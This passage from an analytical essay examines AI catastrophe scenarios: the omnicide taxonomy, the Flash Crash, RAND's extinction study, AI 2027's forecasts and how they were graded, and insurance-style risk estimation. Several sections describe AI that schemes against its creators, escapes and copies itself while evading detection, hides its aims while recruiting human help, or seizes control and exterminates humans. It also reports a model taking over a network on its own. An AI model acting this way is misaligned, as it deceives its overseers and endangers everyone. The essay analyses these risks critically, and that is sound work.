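Bales and Kasirzadeh leave the final steps vague. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician in Toronto, try to spell them out in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They wrote the paper for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask how.

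They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort cases of it with a decision tree. The first step is to determine whether anyone intended to kill. If someone did, the next is whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. An event that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. An intention to kill only some people is enough, so a war between two countries that killed nearly everyone would count as intentional.

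| Who intends to kill | The illustrative story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | A machine economy takes over the land and income that people live on |
| States | Automated drone fleets answer each violation of a border with a larger attack |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease |
| Individuals | Small groups rehearse mass killing in simulated worlds and then attempt it |
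| AI systems | AI systems seize control, win a war with human allies and later exterminate the survivors |

The five categories cover every case by definition, so the tree is a good checklist for preventing omnicide. It isn't evidence that any of the stories will happen.

The story of unintended extinction begins in offices. Critch and Tsimerman offer no remedies, because those raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent a disaster. But people could still change course at several points in the story, and the right-hand column below gives some suggestions.

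| Date in the story | What happens | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Language models handle business correspondence as standard practice in many sectors | Keep staff who know the work and can take it back |
| 2027 | Humanoid robots become common at work, at home and on the street | License them and limit their numbers |
| 2028–29 | People debate whether robots have moral rights; some places later grant them rights equal to those of humans, and AI advisers start to run politicians' policies | Forbid cruelty to robots without giving them votes or property |
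| 2030 | Robots join the workforce as legal persons, become the main producers and consumers, and outnumber human voters | Tax machine income and share it, and reserve political power for people while they still have a majority |
| After 2030 | Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farmland, and food runs short | Protect farmland by law, if people can still pass one |
| A few years later | Machines crush violent protests, and most of the remaining humans starve | Almost nothing |

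The early steps are easy to reverse. A company that regrets using a chatbot for its letters can hire people again. Although no one in the story intends harm, it has a decisive step, which is giving votes to machines that a factory can produce by the million. Once human voters are a minority, people can no longer pass the laws that every later remedy needs. Several barriers then fail together because they all depend on people's ability to pass laws.

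Voters would have to make that mistake in country after country. Any large country that refused would keep its farmland unless its neighbours took it by force, and that would be a war scenario.

The dates look too early, since robots would have to become a common sight in big cities during 2027. The end of farming would probably also take longer than the story allows. The world has about 15 million square kilometres of cropland. A solar farm produces very roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so covering all the cropland with solar farms would produce about 150 terawatts, more than 40 times as much electricity as the world generates now. If machines doubled electricity demand every year from today's level, they would need all that land in five or six years. If demand grew by 3% a year, it would take well over a century. Many people would go hungry long before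 the last field disappeared, because robots with most of the world's income could outbid them for land. But at close to normal growth rates, people would have decades to see the problem coming.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

All these accounts rely on automated systems whose individually reasonable actions combine to produce a terrible result. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page dates their final report to 30 September.

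The market was already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) recalled in *Crash Cart*. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, the investor used a program that aimed to match 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to time or price". The official report did not name the investor, but many press reports had identified it as the asset manager Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The firm said it was one of perhaps 250 trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

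High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell about 3%. Firms that profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Then the computers started trading mostly with one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The selling program responded to this volume by selling faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although within the previous 12 months the same investor had taken more than five hours to complete a sale at least as large. One of the official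 lessons, reprinted in *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), is that high volume does not reliably show that a market has enough willing buyers.

A simplified calculation shows when such a loop speeds up. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *k* trades within a minute, as firms pass it around. The program then sells 9% of that number in the next minute. If *k* is 5, each contract leads to 0.45 further sales, and the effect fades. If *k* is 20, each leads to 1.8, and the selling accelerates until the order is complete or something interrupts it. The turning point is about 11 trades per contract. The market could pass it without anyone at the investment firm wanting a crash or making an unusual decision.

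At 2:45:28, the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause let buyers return and led to the rally. CME Group has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account, since prices steadied as soon as trading resumed.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Some changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3 p.m., less than half an hour after the big sale began. The Dow Jones index, which had dropped by nearly 1,000 points, closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

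Critics doubted the official explanation from the start. The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* criticizes the report for offering impressive graphs but few convincing answers. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that day that he did not intend to complete. He pleaded guilty the following year, and experts still disagree about how much the fake orders mattered. The regulators had spent almost five months studying detailed electronic records of a single afternoon and had not mentioned Sarao. Kasirzadeh's proposed monitors would have to trace causes through politics, public trust and the economy, where the records are much worse.

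The Flash Crash is good evidence for one link in these accounts, that automated systems can turn an ordinary action into a serious disruption within minutes. But it was easy to stop and recover from. All trading in the contract went through one exchange, which could pause it for five seconds, and there is no similar way to pause unemployment or distrust. Share prices can rebound in minutes and exchanges can cancel trades, whereas a destroyed power station takes months to replace. The damage also stayed mostly within finance, unlike that of NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage.

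The financial crisis of 2008 is a closer match for accumulative risk. Bad mortgages and heavy borrowing built up for years, each loan too small to matter, until falling house prices exposed losses at banks around the world. In April 2009 the International Monetary Fund estimated that financial institutions would lose about $4 trillion. That is several times the size of a large-scale crisis, and it happened without AI or a decisive attack. The crisis ended after governments rescued the banks, and the world economy was growing again by 2010.

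### Adaptation and shocks that cancel out

The Flash Crash is also an example of people learning from harm. That same month, the chair of the SEC told Congress about plans to pause trading in any share whose price moved too far. Bales accepts that a dramatic AI accident could likewise lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that governments could use AI to increase their own capacity.

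Shocks can also weaken each other. In the winter of 2020–21, measures against COVID-19 almost eliminated seasonal flu. Someone estimating total deaths by adding the usual flu deaths to the expected COVID-19 deaths would have needed to lower the sum to account for this interaction.

Interacting harms therefore lead to a collapse only if the interaction is strong enough. The arithmetic is the same as in the Flash Crash. Suppose each unit of harm causes half a unit of further harm, which causes a quarter of a unit, and so on. The total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or two units. If each unit causes 0.9 units more, the total is ten. If it causes one unit or more, the harm keeps growing until conditions change. Neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh estimates this number, and their accounts hold only if it is close to one or higher.

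Reducing the number from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the total harm, from ten units to five. Spare hospital beds or manual controls at a power station could therefore prevent far more harm than they seem to when each emergency is considered separately.

Bales's best reply is that adaptation takes money, attention and trust, which a polycrisis would use up. This is persuasive if new harms arrive faster than people can deal with the old ones. But it is in tension with the model's assumption that people can keep up with the pace of change, because a society that can keep up has time to adapt. Without that assumption, the model would be more worrying but less modest.

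### RAND's attempt to construct an extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining three kinds of threat.

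- Nuclear war: if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably still leave survivors.
- Disease: the team considered extinction plausible but very hard to bring about. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Isolated communities would be the main obstacle.
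- Climate change: ordinary warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. Deliberate, secret production of much stronger greenhouse gases on an industrial scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, hide what it was doing while persuading people to help, and keep going after society had collapsed. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The Sociable quotes the same conclusion from the full report, along with a warning that a capable adversary might combine several methods.

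This doesn't necessarily contradict Critch and Tsimerman's unintended extinction, because the two studies examine different routes to extinction. RAND's team looked at weapons and pollution that could wipe people out directly. In Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, robots already control the land and industry, people have openly helped them, and the robots can operate without people. The only condition missing is an objective to cause extinction, which isn't needed because people starve as a side effect.

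The definitions also differ. Omnicide includes the death of *almost* all humans, so the term would still apply if a few hundred thousand farmers survived on mountain land too poor for solar panels. Vermeer would count that as humanity surviving. RAND's argument about scattered survivors is strong against literal extinction, but it does little to rule out a collapse that kills billions or Bales's permanent dictatorship, in which most people might stay alive.

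The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. Once in control, the group argues, an AI would have as much time as it needed to cause extinction. It adds that a more advanced AI need not limit itself to RAND's three methods.

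The second point is right, and it limits what any study of this kind can prove. The Dutch example is weaker because it shows only how few deaths it can take to subdue one country, and permanent control would require leaving no one anywhere able to fight back. The German army had already overrun much of the Netherlands, and the country regained its freedom five years later because other countries kept fighting.

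### Making the claim testable

The hardest problem for accumulative accounts is that almost any outcome can seem to fit them. A crisis after a run of AI harms can be taken as evidence that the harms interacted, and the absence of a crisis as evidence that they are still building up. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity of these accounts an advantage because it draws attention to connections that simpler models leave out. Kasirzadeh also proposes tracking critical thresholds and looking for early warning signs, but leaves the values of those thresholds to later work. Until someone sets a threshold, nobody can tell whether society is approaching it.

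To test whether smaller harms can add up to a catastrophe, researchers would need to specify two harms, which one makes the other worse, by how much, and over what period. Christian Dameff and colleagues measured this kind of effect after criminals disabled the computers of a group of hospitals in San Diego in 2021. Two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked received about 15% more patients a day, and the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes, but both departments kept working.

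The next step would be to compare many such attacks. If Bales is right about exhausted capacity, an attack in a bad flu season should add more deaths than a similar attack in a quiet month. If researchers compared enough attacks to detect a difference and found none, that would be good evidence that hospitals, at least, have more spare capacity than the polycrisis model requires.

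## AI 2027 and the writing of dated scenarios

A story about the future is easier to check if it contains dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published the best-known recent example, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI goes from clumsy assistants in 2025 to systems that surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. Millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

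Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used to work at OpenAI. He wrote the scenario with the forecaster Eli Lifland and two other researchers, and the blogger Scott Alexander made the text more readable.

### From coding assistants to extinction

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so that each model helps build the next. In early 2026, its Agent-1 lets researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could without it. A few months later, the Chinese government starts to merge the country's AI research into one project led by DeepCent. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's research. The company's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and avoid detection. China then steals Agent-2.

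OpenBrain can soon run 200,000 copies of Agent-3, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. *AISN 51*, a newsletter that summarises the story, explains that the next model, Agent-4, schemes against its creators. OpenBrain is unsure whether it can trust Agent-4, but the model has made the company's research 50 times as fast, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going, and superintelligent AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and survives the crisis, but a few people gain power that nobody can take back. The AI is the adversary in this story, unlike in most of the pathways examined so far. People could still stop it at any point before the split, but their fear of losing to a rival makes them less willing to.

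### How the group wrote it

The group wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous one. After reaching an ending, it discarded the draft and repeated the process. It drew on trends in computing power and test scores, about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments, and comments from more than 100 readers. Separate research papers explain the reasoning on computing power, security, the speed of progress and the goals that AI systems might develop.

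The group wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, then wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. The writers' difficulty shows that a good outcome is hard to reach from their assumptions, but it is only weak evidence about the world because critics may reject those assumptions.

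The dates become less reliable as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, the group mostly extended existing trends. From 2027 the story depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. The group thinks events that year could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so a year of change in the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

### The record so far

Kokotajlo's earlier work gave readers a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a scenario running through 2026 that correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, also lists the earlier scenario's errors. It put the export limits in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI-made propaganda it predicted did not happen. One largely accurate scenario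 is modest evidence of skill, because many people write about the future and readers remember those who turned out to be right.

The group has graded *AI 2027* twice. The table shows some of the results.

| In the story | What happened, according to the group |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's yearly revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion in late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
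| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies | The top American companies were zero to two months apart |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | They were about seven months behind |
| China begins to merge its AI research in mid-2026 | There was no sign of it |

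*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) bases its overall grade on how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario. If something takes ten months in the scenario and 20 in reality, the world is moving at 50% of the scenario's pace. It gives a pace of about 65% for 2025 and finds that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In the second half of 2026, AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

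Part of that rise may come from a change in method, because the later grading left out the test scores for mid-2025. The group had predicted a gain of 13 percentage points on SWE-bench, far more than the actual gain of 2.5. The 65% figure is also an average over categories of prediction, and averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%.

Such grades can depend heavily on the baseline. METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, much as the AI Security Institute does for security tasks. By early 2026 this length was growing at 104% of the pace in the AI Futures Project's model of an *AI 2027*-like future. But the graph that the group had shared in 2025 contained an error, and compared with that graph, the length was growing at 66% of the predicted pace.

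The group also graded its own work, although it published the spreadsheet so that others could check the grades. Several of the successes were easy. The group admits, for example, that its account of how companies train models was already true when it appeared.

More important, the record covers only the part of the story that rests on trends, such as sales and test scores. A forecaster could predict these perfectly for two years and still be wrong about whether AI will deceive its makers, which the catastrophe depends on. Some evidence does bear on the January 2027 chapter. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed that it could take over the Zero Energy network without human help, an ability that Agent-2 also has in the story. However, nobody was defending that network, and the test did not show whether the model could copy itself elsewhere and stay hidden.

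### Critics of the dates

Some of the earliest doubts came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the research on dates, had predicted a wait for superhuman coders about three times as long as the group's other forecasters had. Six months after publication, it was still arguing that progress would be slower.

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the mathematics. The group had given substantial weight to a curve on which AI's task length doubles again and again, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for an endless series of doublings is

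T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months, whether AI can currently handle tasks of one minute or one day. The predicted date therefore hardly depends on how capable AI is now, which is a serious fault in a forecast that is supposed to start from the evidence.

AI Futures Project has since rebuilt its model and now gives more weight to other methods. It acknowledges that people disagree strongly about how sharply this curve bends, and that this can lead to very different predictions.

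### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI 2027 authors' median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2028 to 2035. A median is the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. Many readers assumed that the authors expected AGI by 2027, which was the mode, or single most likely year.

The most likely year for AGI to arrive and the median year can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year, and the median is 2030. The group first explained this in a footnote and moved it to the top of the page in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings, though a different title would have prevented more of them.

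The authors' expected dates moved later during 2025. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. The next update made only small changes.

Kokotajlo currently estimates that AI makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over normal speed, and that this gain doubles every five months. He thinks companies could do without human programmers once AI makes those programmers 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. At that rate, going from 1 to 19 would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

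The answer depends heavily on the present speed-up, which nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, a figure from a METR experiment, as roughly the lowest it could be. The answer would then be 44 months. It would be 13 months if the speed-up were 4, the average that Anthropic's staff gave in an internal survey.

Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but the group has also changed what it is forecasting. Its dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. This assumption makes the technical question clearer, but the dates are no longer the group's estimates of when these systems will exist. That difference matters more now that several AI executives have called for a slowdown.

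### One future or several

Scenario writing began as a way to avoid relying on a single prediction. Herman Kahn, the strategist whose escalation ladder Payne adapted for the nuclear games, developed it at RAND in the 1950s. He wrote out different ways a nuclear war might start and end, because he thought officials were refusing to think about them. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack brought the method to the oil company Shell. He gave managers several accounts of how the oil market might develop, including some in which the producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. When an Arab oil embargo began in October 1973 and the price roughly quadrupled within months, Shell's managers had already considered what they would do, without needing a prediction of the date.

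Planners who write several futures still have to choose which ones, and the options multiply quickly with each added variable. Convergence Analysis, a research group, gets nine combinations from three dates for AGI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law, used five variables with 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 variables, which can combine in more than 15 million ways. They surveyed experts, used a computer to find four clusters of answers, and wrote a story for each. The stories depend on the quality of the experts' guesses, but at least represent more than one opinion.

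*The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, takes a simpler approach. It describes five contrasting futures, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, to help governments find policies that would work in all of them. *AI 2027* can't serve this purpose alone because its two endings follow from the same two years of events.

### Testing a policy by writing its future

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who recommends a policy write a plausible scenario in which people adopt it and the world gets better. The writer must keep asking what happens next and whether any government or company could benefit from acting differently. Unlike a pre-mortem, scenario scrutiny starts from the policy and checks whether success can follow.

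The group found a problem in its own plans this way. It wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. When it tried to write this down, the timing did not work, because each country would need to verify that the other had stopped, and much of the technology for that did not exist yet. The group added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story and changed its real policy priorities.

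This is a good result for the method. "The two countries should agree to a pause" sounds complete, and the gap appears only when someone has to put the events in order. But closing it made the plan more demanding, because a government now has to pay for verification technology before there is any agreement to verify, and the technology has to work in time. The line of communication that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 is still far from checking each other's data centres.

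A policy can also fail the test because the story is about a different danger from the one the policy addresses. The group's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm, which would do little to resolve OpenBrain's dilemma over Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. The group accepts that liability might work well against misuse, where courts would still exist to enforce it afterwards. Failing in *AI 2027* is therefore not a good reason to drop a policy meant to prevent epidemics or cyberattacks.

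AI Futures Project published the finished plan in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. It is a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the central proposal a "verified slowdown". One reader soon commented that the group had left out an obvious possibility, that the US government might take over the AI companies. Authors who test their own plan can miss possibilities they would rather not consider, so outside readers are an important part of the method.

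### Why added detail persuades

In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman measured the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, they asked 115 professional analysts about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

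The invasion and the suspension of relations together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the analysts' average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Students made the same error when they estimated the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America. Their average estimate was 2.2% for the flood, but 3.1% for an earthquake in California followed by the flood.

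Each analyst saw only one version, as readers of a scenario usually do. In another experiment, 65% of people made the error when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, but only 25% did when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. Readers of *AI 2027* could imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many China steals an American model, and in how many of those the theft happens in early 2027.

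Defenders of scenarios reply that the stories are meant for finding gaps, not for predicting events. This is a good defense of scenario scrutiny. Any US-China pause would need verification, so the problem with the pause was real however unlikely the rest of the story was.

It works less well for *AI 2027*, which states that its goal was "predictive accuracy". The story's exact sequence of events has already proved wrong, since China did not merge its AI research on schedule and no American company has OpenBrain's lead. The group still considers the story roughly on track, so it is evidently relying on the general course of events and not on the details. That is reasonable, but a reader can't tell from the story which details matter. The group recognises this weakness, and says that giving a probability for each event would interrupt the narrative awkwardly.

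### Anchoring, prophecy and dangerous detail

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be relying on it too much, since even a best guess can be unlikely. The size of OpenBrain's lead is one detail that readers could rely on too much. A company nine months ahead can stop for six months to examine a suspicious model and still be in front, but a company one month ahead can't. A policy that relies on the leader's caution could therefore work in the story and fail in reality. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also by the AI Futures Project, is an alternative scenario in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind. Publishing an alternative is the right remedy, although far more people know the original.

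A scenario can also help bring about what it describes. An American official who reads that China will steal the best models and race to catch up may decide to race harder, and a Chinese official who reads about the American plans may do the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they did not want this effect and hope the events never happen, but they cannot control how readers react.

A warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster. A forecast's record can therefore be misleading, because the forecast itself may have helped to cause or prevent the event. There is no good evidence that *AI 2027* has done either, but a vice president has read it, so it could plausibly influence policy.

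Some details are too dangerous to publish, which is why the organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament did not ask for the reasoning behind estimates of an engineered pandemic. Scenario writers can often avoid this problem by describing people's actions in detail while keeping techniques vague. *AI 2027* mentions that Agent-1 could help terrorists design biological weapons, but gives no method. It gives more detail about the company's assurance to the government that it has trained the model to refuse. Readers can consider whether to trust that assurance without learning anything about weapons.

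### Who writes scenarios, and who judges them

Forecasts of catastrophe are only a small part of scenario writing. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 studies from the past decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies. They sorted the studies by main purpose:

| Main purpose | Studies |
|---|---|
| Learn what the people affected need and value | 22 |
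| Help marginalised groups imagine the future of technology | 12 |
| Provoke thought about ethics | 10 |
| Anticipate threats and risks | 10 |
| Explore reactions to a new technology | 5 |

People without professional expertise in the technology helped to write or judge the scenarios in 64% of the studies. One study, for example, asked tenants in social housing about the security of smart devices in their homes. Such participants may notice harms that experts overlook. Experts wrote *AI 2027* and consulted many people, including dozens of specialists in AI or AI policy. A hospital manager or an electricity engineer might have asked different questions about what happens when AI fails.

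The review covers only one digital library of computing research, so it leaves out most military and business planning. It examines how researchers used scenarios but does not check whether the imagined harms later occurred.

An earlier experiment came close to automating the scrutiny of scenarios. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had the language model GPT-4 write short stories, set in the United States in 2029, about harm from AI in the news media. The model then rewrote each story as if a European rule on labelling AI-made content were in force. The researchers discarded stories that were off topic, and 234 people rated the remaining 117 pairs on scales from one to five.

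The raters gave the original stories an average severity score of 3.66, and the versions with the rule scored 0.38 lower. The drop was clear for harms to jobs and politics, but not for security or social division. These differences could help officials decide which effects of a law to study first.

GPT-4 decided how well the law worked in each story, so the ratings are not evidence that it would work in practice. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the scandal carries a label and news readers all pay attention to the fact-checkers, which real readers often don't do. Scenario scrutiny is supposed to catch this kind of optimistic assumption, but here the raters judged a story that already included it.

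Raters gave the original stories an average plausibility score of 3.94 out of five, and the versions with the rule scored only 0.03 lower. People found both futures about equally plausible, although the two can't both happen. An official deciding which one to prepare for would also need to know how likely each is, and nobody had asked the raters to estimate that.

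## Putting odds and losses on imagined disasters

Insurance companies routinely estimate how often a disaster will happen and how much it will cost. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose applying this skill to AI catastrophes that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios. Independent underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would then estimate each scenario's probability and the loss it would cause. Officials or company managers would combine these figures into an overall estimate and revise it as new scenarios arrived.

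The proposal joins two kinds of work that people usually do separately: writing scenarios such as *AI 2027*, and estimating probabilities.

### Disasters missing from the list

A regulator who assesses a new drug usually knows which harms to look for. If the drug might damage the liver, doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to treat it, so the main question is how often it will happen. The economist Frank Knight described a harder case, in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues think advanced AI is harder still, because nobody can complete the list. An event that nobody has imagined gets no probability, so in practice the people assessing the risk treat it as impossible.

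People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The writer Nassim Taleb calls this the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet. For example, a company might prepare for nothing worse than NotPetya, the costliest cyberattack so far. The day before NotPetya, the same method would have led it to prepare for a much smaller loss.

Carpenter's team divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". Waiting long enough would reveal many of the unimagined ones, but only by letting them happen. The team proposes a repeated procedure to find some of them sooner:

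1. An agency, which could be a public body, an insurer or a non-profit, writes one scenario as a chain of events.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the loss it would cause.
3. They also watch for real events and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a figure for the total known risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the figures.
6. It writes a new scenario and starts again.

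### What terrorism insurers already do

After the attacks of September 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which certain insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) presents the programme's annual "data call" as a model for AI. The US Treasury describes a hypothetical attack, which changes every year (Federal Register, 2026), and asks insurers what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

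The U.S. Treasury's latest *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts insured losses at about $1.5 billion in the 2025 scenario and $14.6 billion in the 2026 scenario, including $12.9 billion from a cyberattack. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion of the 2026 losses and later recovered that money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

This exercise is much easier than the one Carpenter proposes. The Treasury tells insurers how many people die and how far the damage extends, so they mainly have to work out how much of it their policies cover. The total is the sum of what each company would pay, so including hundreds of insurers makes it more complete, but does not provide hundreds of independent opinions about what an attack would do.

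The scenario questions the Treasury describes also don't cover how likely the attack is. The Treasury estimates probabilities with separate software that simulates cyberattacks thousands of times. In one simulation covering 61 insurers, losses averaged $239 million a year. Each year there was a 1% chance of losing at least $3.3 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing at least $49 billion. If the insurers set aside $239 million a year, they would need about 200 years to save $49 billion.

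### The mathematics of rare losses

Carpenter and colleagues use a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. The total loss over *t* years is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the size of one loss. Both are random. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, and one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of the next. The expected loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss from each. The full model also includes slow, continuous losses, but the scenario exercise leaves them out.

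The following example uses invented numbers.

| Event | Loss if it happens | Chance per year | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severe cyberattack | $50 billion | 1 in 200 | $250 million |
| A global collapse of essential services | $2 trillion | 1 in 2,000 | $1 billion |
| Total | | | $1.25 billion |

If nobody had imagined the second event, the estimate would leave out 80% of the expected loss. It would also make losses look far more predictable than they are, because the standard deviation of the yearly loss, a common measure of spread, would fall from about $45 billion to $3.5 billion.

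Historical records would probably not reveal the mistake. Even if both risks had stayed the same for a century, there would be a 95% chance that the larger event had not happened in that time, and an analyst who relied on the records would then put its chance much too low. In the other 5% of cases, the records would usually show the event once, and the analyst would put its chance at 1 in 100 a year, which is 20 times too high.

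An analyst who takes no part in the exercise might still think of the larger event. If the chance of that is π, the average shortfall in the analyst's estimate is

(1 − π) × rate × average loss

With π at 30%, the shortfall in the example is $700 million a year. Carpenter's team also considers analysts who get better at noticing new dangers over time, in which case the exercise helps most in its early rounds, before they catch up.

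The proof that scenarios improve on history is weaker than it sounds because it measures the analyst's shortfall against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk, which nobody knows. The team allows for mistakes by underwriters but assumes that overestimates and underestimates of the losses cancel out on average. Without that assumption, adding a scenario can make the total less accurate. Suppose the underwriters put the annual chance of the $2 trillion event at 1 in 500 when it is 1 in 2,000. Their estimate is $3 billion a year too high, while an analyst who ignored the event would be only $1 billion too low. Including an imagined event reduces the error in dollars only if the underwriters' estimate of its expected annual loss is less than twice the true figure.

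That standard is hard to meet when estimates from experts on AI and epidemics differ by factors of hundreds. But it treats the two kinds of mistake as equally harmful, and a government that leaves out a real catastrophe may do far more harm than one that prepares too much.

### Fault trees and event trees

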